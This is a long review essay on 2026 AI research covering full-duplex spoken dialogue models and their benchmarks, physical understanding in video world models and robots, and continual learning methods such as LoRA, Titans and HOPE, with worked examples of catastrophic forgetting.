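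*Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how the performance of four publicly available full-duplex models changes during long conversations. A simulated user held 90 conversations with each model, each meant to last ten minutes, and ended a conversation early if the model failed to answer three times in a row. 96.7% of conversations with Moshi, a French system from 2024, ended early for this reason. PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat kept talking, but their average scores for sensible replies fell from above 4.6 out of 5 to barely above 1. MiniCPM-o 4.5 stayed coherent but became slower and slower, until two thirds of its conversations had ended early. The simulated user never interrupted and always gave way, so real conversations may be harder.

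Kim and colleagues tried a remedy that required no new principle. They used one copy of each model to teach another. The first copy held a conversation in short stretches, with a written summary of what had gone before, so it never reached the length at which it failed. The second processed the whole conversation without a break and learned to make the same predictions as the first. The team also compressed older speech while keeping recent speech in full detail. With both changes, three models remained coherent for 20 minutes, twice the length of the training conversations, and the memory they needed grew more than 90% more slowly. Twenty minutes is still much shorter than a working day, and deciding what a model should remember for weeks is a question about long-term memory.

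OpenAI handles the same problem outside the model. Uberti and Malkani explain that when a call gets too long, the system shortens the record of the conversation and loads it into a second copy of the model while the first keeps talking. Both copies run until the second has caught up, and then the system switches to it without a pause in the sound.

### What the measurements show

Thinking Machines compared its model with OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0, which still relied on a turn detector. The table shows OpenAI's model at its fastest setting and at its strongest reasoning setting.

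| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-realtime-2.0, strongest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying (FD-bench v1) | 0.40 s | 1.18 s | 1.63 s |
| Interruptions, murmurs and other voices (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 |
| Following instructions in a long spoken exchange (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Questions about a video, asked aloud (QIVD) | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.2% |

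The delay is the least impressive of these differences. Google's turn-based Gemini 3.1 Flash Live replied in 0.57 seconds at its fastest setting, so engineering had already made turn-based systems nearly as fast. The designs differ more clearly on FD-bench v1.5, which tests what a model does when the user interrupts, murmurs "uh-huh", speaks to someone else or has people talking in the background. Gemini scored 54.3, more than 23 points behind. GPT-realtime-2.0 gained only one point from more reasoning, as one would expect if its problem was in the turn detector and not in the LLM. The test uses prerecorded audio, though, so it can't measure how a person would react to the model's timing.

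The Thinking Machines model does less well on the tests of understanding. It trails the strongest setting of GPT-realtime-2.0 by about five points in following spoken instructions, and even that system's fastest setting beats it on video questions. This may be partly because of its size. The model has 276 billion weights but uses only 12 billion of them for each token, and the lab says its larger models are still too slow to answer every 200 milliseconds.

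The lab also designed two tests for abilities that existing tests leave out. TimeSpeak checks whether a model can speak at set times, for instance by reminding someone to breathe in and out every four seconds. CueSpeak requires the model to talk while the user is talking, for example to supply the right word whenever the user slips into another language. Another LLM grades each reply, which counts only if both its meaning and its timing are right.

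For vision, the lab adapted three existing collections of video. In one, the model counts repetitions of an exercise aloud; in another, it waits silently until the video shows the answer to a question; and in the third, it says "start" and "stop" as an action begins and ends. According to the lab, no existing model could do any of these tasks meaningfully, and they either stayed silent or answered wrongly.

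The company built these tests around its own product's main advantage, so turn-based systems had almost no chance. The results show that the new model can do something the older systems can't, but they are poor evidence of how well it does it. Some of the tasks also have simple workarounds. A harness with a timer could manage the breathing exercise, though not the foreign words. A week after the preview, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers $100,000 each for work on interactivity, and listed independent, fair evaluations among the work the lab wanted.

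### Moshi, DuplexOmni and a way to convert finished models

gentic.news traces Thinking Machines' design to Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai described in October 2024. Moshi compresses sound into 80-millisecond frames and models the user's speech, its own speech and the text of its own speech together. It showed that a neural network could listen and talk at once, but its makers had aimed more for speed than for intelligence. *SALMONN-omni* reports that models of this kind perform considerably worse in speech than in text.

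The research system in *DuplexOmni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) addresses that weakness much as Thinking Machines does, by dividing the work between a model that handles the conversation and a replaceable outside model that does the slower reasoning. The conversational model works in slices of 480 milliseconds. In each slice, it takes in sound and a video frame, outputs an interpretation of what the user means, determines whether to call the outside model, and produces the next 480 milliseconds of speech. In most of the experiments, the outside model was a small version of Google's Gemini that had not been trained to work with DuplexOmni.

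Longer slices fill the context more slowly. Ten minutes contain 7,500 of Moshi's frames, 1,250 of DuplexOmni's slices, and 600 of the one-second chunks that OpenBMB's *Duplex Mode Details* specifies for MiniCPM-o. Longer slices also give the model more time to compute, but it can't react to anything until the next slice begins, so one-second chunks are too long for a well-timed "mm-hmm".

Much of the work on DuplexOmni went into training data. Ordinary records of dialogue contain the words but not the timing, so a model can't learn from them when to stop or wait. Huang and colleagues had one program, the Writer, compose scenes in which, for example, a user asks for a calculation and then interrupts to add a condition she forgot. Another, the Director, marked the exact word at which she starts talking, the word at which the assistant stops, and the points at which background reasoning should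 begin and pause. A speech generator then voiced the scene. The team built about 620,000 outlines of such situations. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) finds that training data is the bottleneck across the field, because many designs could in principle handle overlapping speech but the systems do only what that data contained.

Work from October 2026 suggests that training from scratch, which Thinking Machines chose, is not essential. In *D2*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with finished turn-based speech models, taught their encoders to work on a continuous stream, and then trained the models on full-duplex conversation. The version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni took its turn correctly 99.2% of the time, with an average delay of 521 milliseconds, and handled 99.5% of interruptions. So a developer can start from a finished part if she can retrain it, but merely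 connecting it to other parts does not achieve the same result.

### What companies released from July to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-Live in ChatGPT on July 8. Its voice model is full duplex, decides many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool, and passes hard questions to GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that accuracy rose from 45.3% in Advanced Voice Mode to 84.2% in GPT-Live on GPQA, a test of expert science questions, and from 0.7% to 75.2% on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts on the web. These gains come mostly from the background model, and they show that fluent speech no longer has to come with weak reasoning.

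In September OpenAI opened the voice model to other developers for five cents a minute. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench over its last turn-based model. That is close to the 31-point lead that Thinking Machines had measured over a slightly older one, though the versions of the test may differ. The two companies removed the turn detector separately and improved by similar amounts, which is stronger evidence that removing it helps than either company's own benchmarks. Speak, a language-teaching company, told OpenAI that its tutor now interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems.

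On November 30 Alibaba's Qwen team followed with a preview of Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, which puts the user's speech and the model's speaking state on one timeline. 凤凰网科技's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026) reports that users can add conditions to a task, change it or cancel it while a background model works on it. The voice model kept talking through about 97% of listeners' murmurs of agreement, and it can recover after stopping or interrupting by mistake. It was weaker at using tools, completing 58% of tool-using tasks on the first attempt. Thinking Machines had reported 68% in May on what appears to be the same test.

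That July, Thinking Machines itself released something different, a general model called Inkling whose weights anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) still described the interaction system as something the lab had "previewed".

Spoken conversation between one person and a machine became an ordinary product within the year. Combining conversation with video made less progress. GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing, so users who wanted either had to go back to the older voice modes. None of the benchmarks above tests anything like the new colleague's interruption about the skipped field, or a call with three people.

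### Why joining parts is hard

OpenAI needed six months to build the system behind GPT-Live, even though it already had strong models to run in the background and experience with live audio. Some of the work was on infrastructure. The engineers rewrote the audio delivery software in a faster programming language, and 95% of frames then arrived with a smoothness that only half had reached before. They also cut the number of message exchanges needed to open a call over the network from six to one.

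Other problems came from connecting the parts. The rest of ChatGPT, including its display and parts of its safety monitoring, was still built for conversations made up of separate messages. Because the voice model no longer used turns, OpenAI had to write a program that reconstructs them from overlapping speech and decides whether an "okay" is a message or just encouragement to keep talking. If the program decides too early, the record is wrong, and if it waits, everything that depends on the record is late. The old turn detector faced the same tradeoff, but the new program's mistakes don't spoil the conversation.

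Other faults appeared only when the parts ran together under real conditions. Before the launch, OpenAI fed a share of live ChatGPT calls to the new system without letting users hear it. A supporting component became overloaded well before the point expected from load tests, and requests piled up behind it. Long calls strained memory. Hanging up could also go wrong, because the order of events sometimes differed between two parts of the system. Uberti and Malkani note that short tests rarely revealed these problems, which depended on elapsed time and on how several services behaved together.

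Training everything inside one model has its own difficulties. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling*, find that interference between speech and text in a full-duplex model substantially degrades its knowledge. *AdaptDuplex* (2026) warns that a model which must learn the format, timing and production of speech at once has trouble separating the three. For *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central problem is learning when to start, pause or end an answer. Researchers are addressing all three problems with familiar tools, such as separate pathways for sound and meaning, staged training and reinforcement learning.

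One developer who worked on two projects to assemble a whole mind from separate programs called the experience a nightmare. But he expected LLMs to make it easier, because a general model is better at directing other programs and using what they return. A sceptic in the same discussion thought the connections would have to be learned rather than written by hand, and that this would be a bottleneck.

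### Which joins a developer can build by hand

The voice systems of 2026 suggest that both were right, but about different connections. The connection between the voice model and the reasoning model can tolerate a delay of several seconds, and most of what passes through it can be written down. Developers build that connection by hand and can replace the reasoning model. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra in some of its September tests, and its customers can use another company's model. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* says that Thinking Machines trained its two models jointly, but the lab's own post describes joint training only for the parts of the interaction model. Whichever account is right, GPT-Live and DuplexOmni work with background models that their developers can replace.

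The connection between listening and speaking is different because it requires a decision several times a second, and the right decision can depend on a word, a tone and a glance at once. Hand-written rules never got this right. BlogGeek.me's *OpenAI just changed how Voice AI is built* notes that OpenAI removed turn detection instead of improving it. As a result, one OpenAI customer, whose software talks to patients, was able to remove 23,000 lines of code. Thinking Machines cites the bitter lesson to support the same choice.

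Developers could not build real-time conversation by connecting finished parts, so the literal wiring claim fails here. The broader engineering claim holds up well, because they needed no principle that was missing in 2024. They trained models to predict the next token in a new kind of sequence, and manufactured the training examples they lacked. This supports Khoja and Hiscott, who had classed hearing and speed as problems for business-as-usual research. GPT-Live came about 21 months after Moshi. OpenAI's rebuild fits Conjecture's six months exactly, but only if we start counting after Kyutai had shown that the method worked.

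Whether the same approach will close other gaps depends largely on the supply of examples. An LLM can write a dialogue and a speech generator can perform it, so a laboratory can cheaply produce hundreds of thousands of examples of interruptions. It has no comparable way to produce examples of what a person learns by turning a pump over in their hands.

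## Whether physical understanding and action need a new kind of model

Video does give developers a large supply of physical examples. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of it. People disagree about whether the methods that work on text will also work on video, and whether a model can learn to act just by watching.

### How video and movement differ from text

Text is already divided into words, and words like "pump" and "crack" exist because people found those things worth naming. A model that learns from text therefore starts with human choices about what matters. Raw video is not divided up this way. A four-second clip of 33 frames, each 512 by 896 pixels, contains about 45 million colour values, and nothing in them marks where a pump ends and the table under it begins.

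A video can also continue in far more ways than a model can list, which is why LeCun wants models to predict summaries instead of pixels. Learning to act is a further difficulty, because a recording may not show what determines an action's consequences. A repair video shows a wrench turning, but not how hard the mechanic pulled or what would have happened if she had pulled harder. Robot recordings include the commands behind each movement, but they are scarce. V-JEPA 2 learned about actions from less than 62 hours of them, while its training used roughly 16,000 times as much ordinary video. Physical mistakes, such as snapping a fitting, are also harder to undo than a programming agent's bad edit.

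The lack of ready-made units is the easiest of these problems to test, because a network might learn its own. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to compress the changes in a four-second clip into 256 symbols from a vocabulary of 25,000. A second network redraws the clip from those symbols and the first frame. Since the first frame shows what everything looks like, the symbols mainly need to describe how things move. When the team edited the first frame and kept the symbols, liquid in the new scene poured and spread as it had in the original.

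Shang and colleagues then added the symbols to the vocabulary of a small model that reads text and images, and trained it to predict the next symbol, much as an LLM predicts the next word. PhiZero scored 41.2 on Physics-IQ Verified, which compares generated videos with footage of real events. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 scored 26.5, and the generator the team used to build PhiZero's second network scored 21.2. Next-token prediction can therefore work on video once a network has learned suitable units, though PhiZero did poorly on a harder test of physical understanding.

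### What general training has improved

People who favour the engineering view reply that ordinary multimodal training, in which one network learns from text, images and video together, is already improving physical understanding. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress in AI to improve it along with other abilities.

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *PhysVista*. They asked 16 models mostly multiple-choice questions about real and AI-generated videos. On questions about causes and the order of events, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 62.7%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.9%, compared with 57.6% for Opus 4.6, which came out about seven months earlier. None of these four models is a dedicated world model.

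The gains were uneven. GPT-6 Sol put shuffled frames in the right order 83% of the time, twice as often as GPT-5.2. But when the models saw the start of an event and had to choose what happened next, GPT-6 Sol scored 47% and GPT-5.2 scored 48%. Anthropic's models improved on this task from 48% to 59%. Both companies' models gained 11 to 13 points on counterfactual questions, such as what would happen on a cobbled road instead of ice, but the best score was just under 50%. To plan an action, a system needs to predict events and reason about counterfactuals, and even the best of these models are far from reliable at either.

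### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic computer-generated videos to test a simpler ability, whether a model can tell that an event is impossible. It covers four principles that children grasp early: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move without jumping from place to place, and do not pass through one another.

Each scene has four versions. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes direction or continues straight. Going straight is physically possible only without the bricks, and a sudden turn is possible only with them. A model therefore has to connect the movement with the obstacle, which is often out of view at the crucial moment, rather than learn that one kind of movement is suspicious.

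Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the main results from 2025 and the newest ones.

| Who or what | Date | How the judgment was made | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2025 | Majority of three viewers | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Answered a question about the video | 55.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 2025 | Size of its prediction error | 57.5% |
| Several video models | June 2026 | Classifiers trained on their representations | About 55% to 68%, depending on model and principle |
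| PhiZero | July 2026 | Which of two videos it found more probable | 56.3% |
| V-JEPA 2 | November 2026 | Classifier trained on its representations | 57.9% |

The June figures come from *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026). They are the highest, but the classifiers had training examples and the 2025 judgments were made without any, so the comparison is not quite fair. The main set has about a thousand videos, so chance alone can move a score by about three points either way, and most of the differences between systems mean little.

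A year of work on dedicated video models has thus brought hardly any clear progress on this test. But the table omits the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it can't refute Khoja and Hiscott's prediction that general progress would help. Meta's *Leaderboard* offers a good way to check, because it scores entries on 344 further videos whose answers Meta keeps private.

Some of the difficulty may come from limited memory. LeCun's earlier V-JEPA scored 98% on the first version of IntPhys, which has simple scenes, but only 54% on IntPhys 2. The new test hides objects for longer, and the models process only a short stretch of video at a time, so they may no longer have information about the bricks when the ball goes through them. Without it, they can't detect that the event is impossible.

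*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes a problem that better memory would not obviously fix. Researchers often treat a model's prediction error as a measure of surprise, expecting it to be higher for impossible events. The team rendered a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a hole, then either stopping at the height of the platform or continuing to fall. V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, even when there was a platform to stop it. The error depended on how the ball moved, regardless of whether that movement was possible. Using a single error cutoff to identify impossible events misclassified about 69% of the possible ones.

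The same team's results for planning were more encouraging. In three world models that take actions as input, substituting a wrong action raised the error, so the models had learned that different actions lead to different results. But colour changes also raised the error, which could mislead a planner when the lighting changes.

V-JEPA 2 looks much stronger on Physion, a test of predicting whether two objects in a simulated scene will touch. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on its representations and got 73.2% right, against 74.2% for people. But the model disagreed with the majority of people on 26% of the scenes. They would disagree on about 39% if their mistakes were unrelated, so their mistakes partly overlap. The model did 12 points better than people on scenes in which objects link together, and about 10 points worse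 on dominoes, where one event leads to another. Li and colleagues suspect that it relies on regularities in the visible scene and does not simulate what comes next. Their evidence is correlational, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Seeing, reasoning and expecting

Some of these failures could be errors of perception. As evidence, Khoja and Hiscott cite the visual IQ test on which leading models score much higher when they get each puzzle as text, with the best models then beating most people.

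But besides making up for poor vision, a description supplies units that the picture lacks. Someone who writes "two black triangles, then three" has already decided that shape, colour and number matter and that exact position does not. This result therefore fits LeCun's view about as well as Khoja and Hiscott's. All three expect models to have trouble turning images into useful representations, but LeCun disagrees with the other two about whether ordinary training will fix it.

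Poor perception can't explain all of the mistakes models make about physical events. In the PhysVista tests, GPT-5.2 ranked third of 16 models at describing physical scenes but fourteenth at reasoning about them. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a different fault. In one of its test videos, a ball rolls past a row of dominoes without touching them, and the dominoes stay up. GPT-4o reported the collision that usually happens in such videos. Another model, VideoLLaMA3, made similar mistakes, although it correctly noticed the gap between the ball and the dominoes when asked about a single frame. Its answer about the whole event followed the usual pattern instead of what it could detect in the frame. Training it on physics questions made this worse, because it used correct concepts to explain a collision that never took place.

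Zhao and colleagues then built pairs of similar videos, one with the expected event and one without, and counted a model as right only if it judged both correctly. Random yes-or-no answers would score 25%. VideoLLaMA3 scored 14%, because it often gave both videos the same answer. Its score rose to 42% after brief extra training on 660 pairs, in which it had to describe what it saw before explaining it. Another model's score rose from 13% to 46%. These scores are still low, but the large improvement came from better examples and a familiar training method, as the engineering view would predict.

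*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same reliance on expectation in models' numerical answers about videos. The models depended more on facts memorised in training than on what the video showed. This would be dangerous in pump inspection, because most pumps are not cracked and a model could miss one that is.

### World models that plan

The dedicated route has produced robots that can act after very little robot training, such as the V-JEPA 2 arms that moved cups and boxes in unfamiliar laboratories. Each arm had a single low-resolution camera, a two-fingered gripper and no sense of touch. It could move at most about 13 centimetres at a time, and had to finish each movement before the system chose the next. To move an object, the system worked towards three goal pictures in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. People supplied the pictures, and so did part of the planning by dividing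 the task into stages.

A fixed world model also goes wrong when the world changes. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) gives the example of a robot that meets new lighting or an object lighter than it expected. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, had the model keep learning while it plans. It chooses a series of actions, carries out the first few, and compares the representation it predicted, ẑ′, with that of what the camera now shows, z′. Before planning again, it makes one small correction:

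new weights = old weights − η × gradient of ‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

The gradient shows how the prediction error would change if each weight changed slightly, and η sets the size of the correction. The system updates only a few layers and uses only its five most recent observations, so the update adds at most about 0.03 seconds to each round of planning. Nobody has to label the right answer, because the system can compare its prediction with what it observes next.

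In a simulated game of pushing a block to a target, a model trained on 1,000 examples succeeded 28% of the time with fixed weights and 61% with corrections. A fixed model trained on 16 times as many examples reached only 44%. In mazes with new layouts, success rose from 53% to 79% with the best choice of layers. Corrections helped much less when the researchers recoloured the block, probably because the model used colour to tell the block from the target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that corrections may not be enough when a new situation has features that were absent from training.

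All these tests used flat, simulated worlds, and the system returned to its original weights before each attempt. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), which builds on the method, describes the same reset after every task. A robot that had worked out how heavy a pump was would have to work it out again on the next task.

Specialised training can help without LeCun's architecture. *RoboProbe* (2026) compared five video generators on robot tasks and counted physical violations, such as solid objects passing through each other. On average, the two general generators committed more violations than the three designed for physical AI. All five generate video, so designing the three for physical tasks made a difference even though they still produce pixels.

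### General models with a body

The other route is to have a general model control a robot. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The trial was a proof of concept, but it took place in a working factory, a much harder setting than a simulated maze.

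The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis went further in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) by giving general-purpose LLMs control of a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. With so few attempts, its true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some of the credit may also belong to the harness that turns an LLM's output into movement. Even so, a model used mainly for text and computer work directed a simulated body well enough to succeed more often than not.

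| Result | Setting | Success | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories | 80% with a cup, 65% with a box | Touch, fragile objects, dividing a task into stages |
| AdaJEPA | Simulated blocks and mazes | Up to 79% in new mazes | Real robots, keeping what it learns |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Car parts in a factory | 96% | Unfamiliar homes, unforeseen jobs, weeks without supervision |
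| GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated humanoid, ten tasks | 61% | Real hardware, touch, wear and breakage |

The tasks are too different for these percentages to show which route is better. But the results do show that useful physical work in a controlled setting does not require LeCun's architecture. None of them comes close to showing that a robot can learn new household jobs within hours, which would be the strongest evidence against his view.

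Operating for long periods is a particularly demanding test. If the 96% success rate applies to each part, a robot that packs 500 parts a day will fail on about 20 of them. A person in a factory can sort these out, but in a home kitchen there may be nobody to help, and some failures, such as a dropped glass, can't be undone. Kitchens also differ from one another, while a factory keeps its parts, lighting and layout much the same from day to day.

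AI is further behind on touch. When the new colleague found the cracked fitting by turning the pump over, she might also have felt the edge of the crack or a slight movement under her thumb. Cameras and video training don't give a model either sensation. Even watching hands is difficult for models. NYU CDS describes stroke rehabilitation research in which advanced models could struggle to describe how a patient's hand moved and what it did with objects.

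### Whether intelligence needs a body

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) describes a much older disagreement behind these experiments. One side thinks an understanding of the world can emerge from predicting what happens next. The other, which includes proponents of embodied cognition, thinks a learner has to interact with the world, because trying things and seeing the results is an important part of how people develop physical intuition.

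The best argument for interaction is that it can help distinguish causes from correlations. A model that only watches may learn that pumps with cracked fittings tend to leak, but older pumps might have both more cracks and more worn seals, so the seals could be the cause. Someone can find out which one causes the leak by replacing only the fitting. More video of the same kind may never settle the question.

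That argument requires actions, but the learner does not need its own body. A system could ask a technician to replace the fitting and watch the result, or experiment in a simulator. Simulated examples already help, since PhiZero's score fell from 41.2 to 37.7 without them. But a simulator contains only the physics its programmers built in, and few have modelled how a hairline crack in a worn fitting behaves under pressure.

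Human development gives mixed evidence about how much intelligence depends on physical action. Babies look longer at some impossible events before they can crawl, so they don't need much practice with objects to form basic expectations, though evolution may have given them a head start. Children with spinal muscular atrophy who never walk usually develop normal intelligence, so human intelligence doesn't depend on a full range of movement. But these children can still feel, look around and get other people to move things for them, and nobody has grown up without any way to affect the world.

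Part of the answer depends on how AGI is defined. Only the charter's definition counts manual skill, so a system could meet the cognitive definition without being able to pick up the pump. It would still have to notice the crack on a video call, predict what the crack will do and ask the person holding the pump to press on the fitting.

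## Whether learning on the job needs a new idea

AdaJEPA, the robot planner that corrected its predictions as it worked, reset to its original weights before each new attempt. A released LLM normally doesn't change its weights at all while it works. Suppose the new colleague were such a model, and on Monday she found the cracked fitting and heard from the supplier that this batch always cracks in the same place. She would still inspect the next pump on Tuesday with the same weights she had before.

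Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database, much as it would read an attached file. The article compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The arrangement also wastes work. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview with the Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa, says that programming agents re-read a company's whole codebase every time someone starts a new session.

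Developers have good reasons to freeze the weights anyway. One set of weights can serve many users at once, which is much cheaper than keeping a separate version for each. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could train it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. But even a developer who accepted these drawbacks would run into catastrophic forgetting.

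### How a new lesson overwrites an old one

Suppose a tiny network decides which form each customer needs by computing a score:

score = w₁ × (customer is an institution) + w₂ × (customer treats patients)

Each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The target score is 1 for the standard form and −1 for the special form, and the network chooses the standard form if the score is above zero and the special form if it is below. The network has already learned that universities need the standard form, and its weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It correctly gives a university a score of 1, but it also gives a hospital a score of 1, even though hospitals need the special form.

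Now the developer trains the network on hospitals alone. The hospital's score has to fall by 2. Both weights contribute equally to that score, so the training procedure lowers each by 1, to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1. The hospital now scores −1, as it should. But the university's score has dropped to 0, so the network's output no longer indicates which form a university needs. Training didn't penalise this change because it included no universities.

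The network could have learned both lessons, since w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2 would get both customers right. If the developer alternates between training on universities and hospitals, the weights move step by step towards those values. Developers of large models use the same remedy when they mix old training material with new. Having billions of weights instead of two doesn't remove the problem, because each weight in an LLM still takes part in many skills. Researchers first saw this forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger LLMs forget more.

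Freezing a neural network's weights would prevent it from forgetting anything, but also from learning anything new. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* traces this trade-off, called the stability–plasticity dilemma, to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) write that engineers have many techniques for managing the trade-off but little theory for predicting when one will fail. They propose a theory for very wide networks that draws on statistical mechanics.

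Continual learning methods can work well on narrow tasks. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of data from the manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. A model that predicts maintenance has to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the older ones, and factories produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included training only on the newest data. But the task stayed the same while the products changed, and somebody had already organised the data, whereas a new employee has to work out for herself which of the day's events contained a lesson.

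### Where a system can keep what it learns

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning within the context window, in an external store and in the system's own parameters, such as its weights. The main candidates for learning on the job include all three kinds.

| Method | What it stores | When the stored material changes | What remains after the session |
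|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text of the session | With every message | Nothing, unless the harness reloads it |
| Notes and retrieval | Text in files or a database | Whenever the model or harness writes to them | The files |
| Adapters | A small set of added weights | In a separate training run | The added weights |
| Test-time training | Adjustments to some of the weights | During the task | Usually nothing |
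| Titans | Associations in a small memory network | As text arrives, and most when it is surprising | The memory network, if the developer saves it |
| HOPE | Patterns in layers that change at different speeds | Often in fast layers, rarely in slow ones | The changed layers, if the developer saves them |

Long context is the simplest approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a new task from examples in its context, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could later take in about two million tokens, roughly 25 novels. This is a powerful way to learn within one session, but the material disappears when the session ends. Models also tend to use the material less well as it gets longer, a problem engineers call context rot.

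Notes last longer, and an AI system can use them through retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020. The system searches an external store and copies the relevant passages into the context. A note that one batch of fittings cracks near the thread could help the colleague for years, but she would still have to recognise that the fact was worth recording, find the note at the right moment and notice when it was out of date. Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as how an experienced inspector holds a pump to the light.

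Adapters put the lesson into weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original table of weights W alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 trainable weights, about 0.4% as many. In the network that chooses forms, freezing w₁ and training only w₂ gives w₂ = −2, and both customers get the right form. That worked because somebody chose the right weight to train. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. An adapter that learns one lesson after another can also overwrite earlier lessons.

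In test-time training, the system turns the material it is given into training examples, for instance by predicting each part of a long document from the part before. It then adjusts some of its weights before answering. AdaJEPA does this with video. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) points out that the method contributes to continual learning only when the system keeps the useful adjustments, and so far researchers usually discard them. Keeping them would bring back the risk of forgetting. Also, a system that gets better at predicting the company's emails does not necessarily get better at handling its disputes.

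### Titans and HOPE

Google's researchers have tried to build lasting memory into the network itself. Their Titans design, from December 2024, places a small memory network beside a larger model whose weights stay fixed. The memory network learns to connect a cue, k, such as a hospital's name, with what belongs to it, v, such as the right form. Leaving out a term that carries momentum from earlier updates, the rule is

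new M = (1 − α) × old M − θ × gradient of ‖M(k) − v‖²

M stands for the memory network's weights, and M(k) is what the network currently recalls for the cue k. The weights change a lot if the network recalls the wrong form, because M(k) is then far from v, and hardly at all if it recalls the right one. α sets how fast old material fades, and θ scales each correction.

Fading is necessary because a network of fixed size cannot store everything. If α stayed at 1%, an association would lose half its strength after 69 updates unless it was refreshed. Titans learns to vary α so that some associations last longer. On a test that scatters facts through very long texts, a version trained for the task still answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the texts were a million tokens long. However, this is a test of reading, and the largest Titans model had only 760 million weights.

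Nested Learning, which the same group presented in November 2025, goes further by treating a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In HOPE, the model that demonstrates the idea, some layers change quickly as text arrives and others change slowly, so new learning should not immediately disturb what the model learned earlier. The researchers took the idea partly from brain waves, whose fast and slow rhythms coordinate different groups of neurons.

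In the example of choosing forms, having the weights learn at different speeds slows forgetting but does not stop it. Suppose w₁ learns a tenth as fast as w₂. After training on hospitals, w₁ is 0.82 and w₂ is −1.82, so the hospital scores −1, the university still scores 0.82, and both get the right form. But if the network then learns about one new kind of institution after another, each needing the special form and each with its own weight, w₁ keeps falling. After eight kinds, counting hospitals, w₁ is below zero and universities get the wrong form.

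Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, makes the same criticism of Nested Learning. He told Transformer that the idea was not new and that its inventors were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". One experiment showed a considerably larger improvement than that. Models learned to translate two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model, given the material in its context, lost its ability to translate the first language when it learned the second, while a version with memory that updated at three speeds kept nearly all of that ability.

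Liu's more serious objection is that people still prepared the lessons. In his view, a system that learns as people do would have to collect its own training data from whatever happens to it, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the result without damaging what it already knows. The translation experiment tested only the last of these. He also expects systems with several learning processes to be hard to control, because nobody can tell which process caused a mistake.

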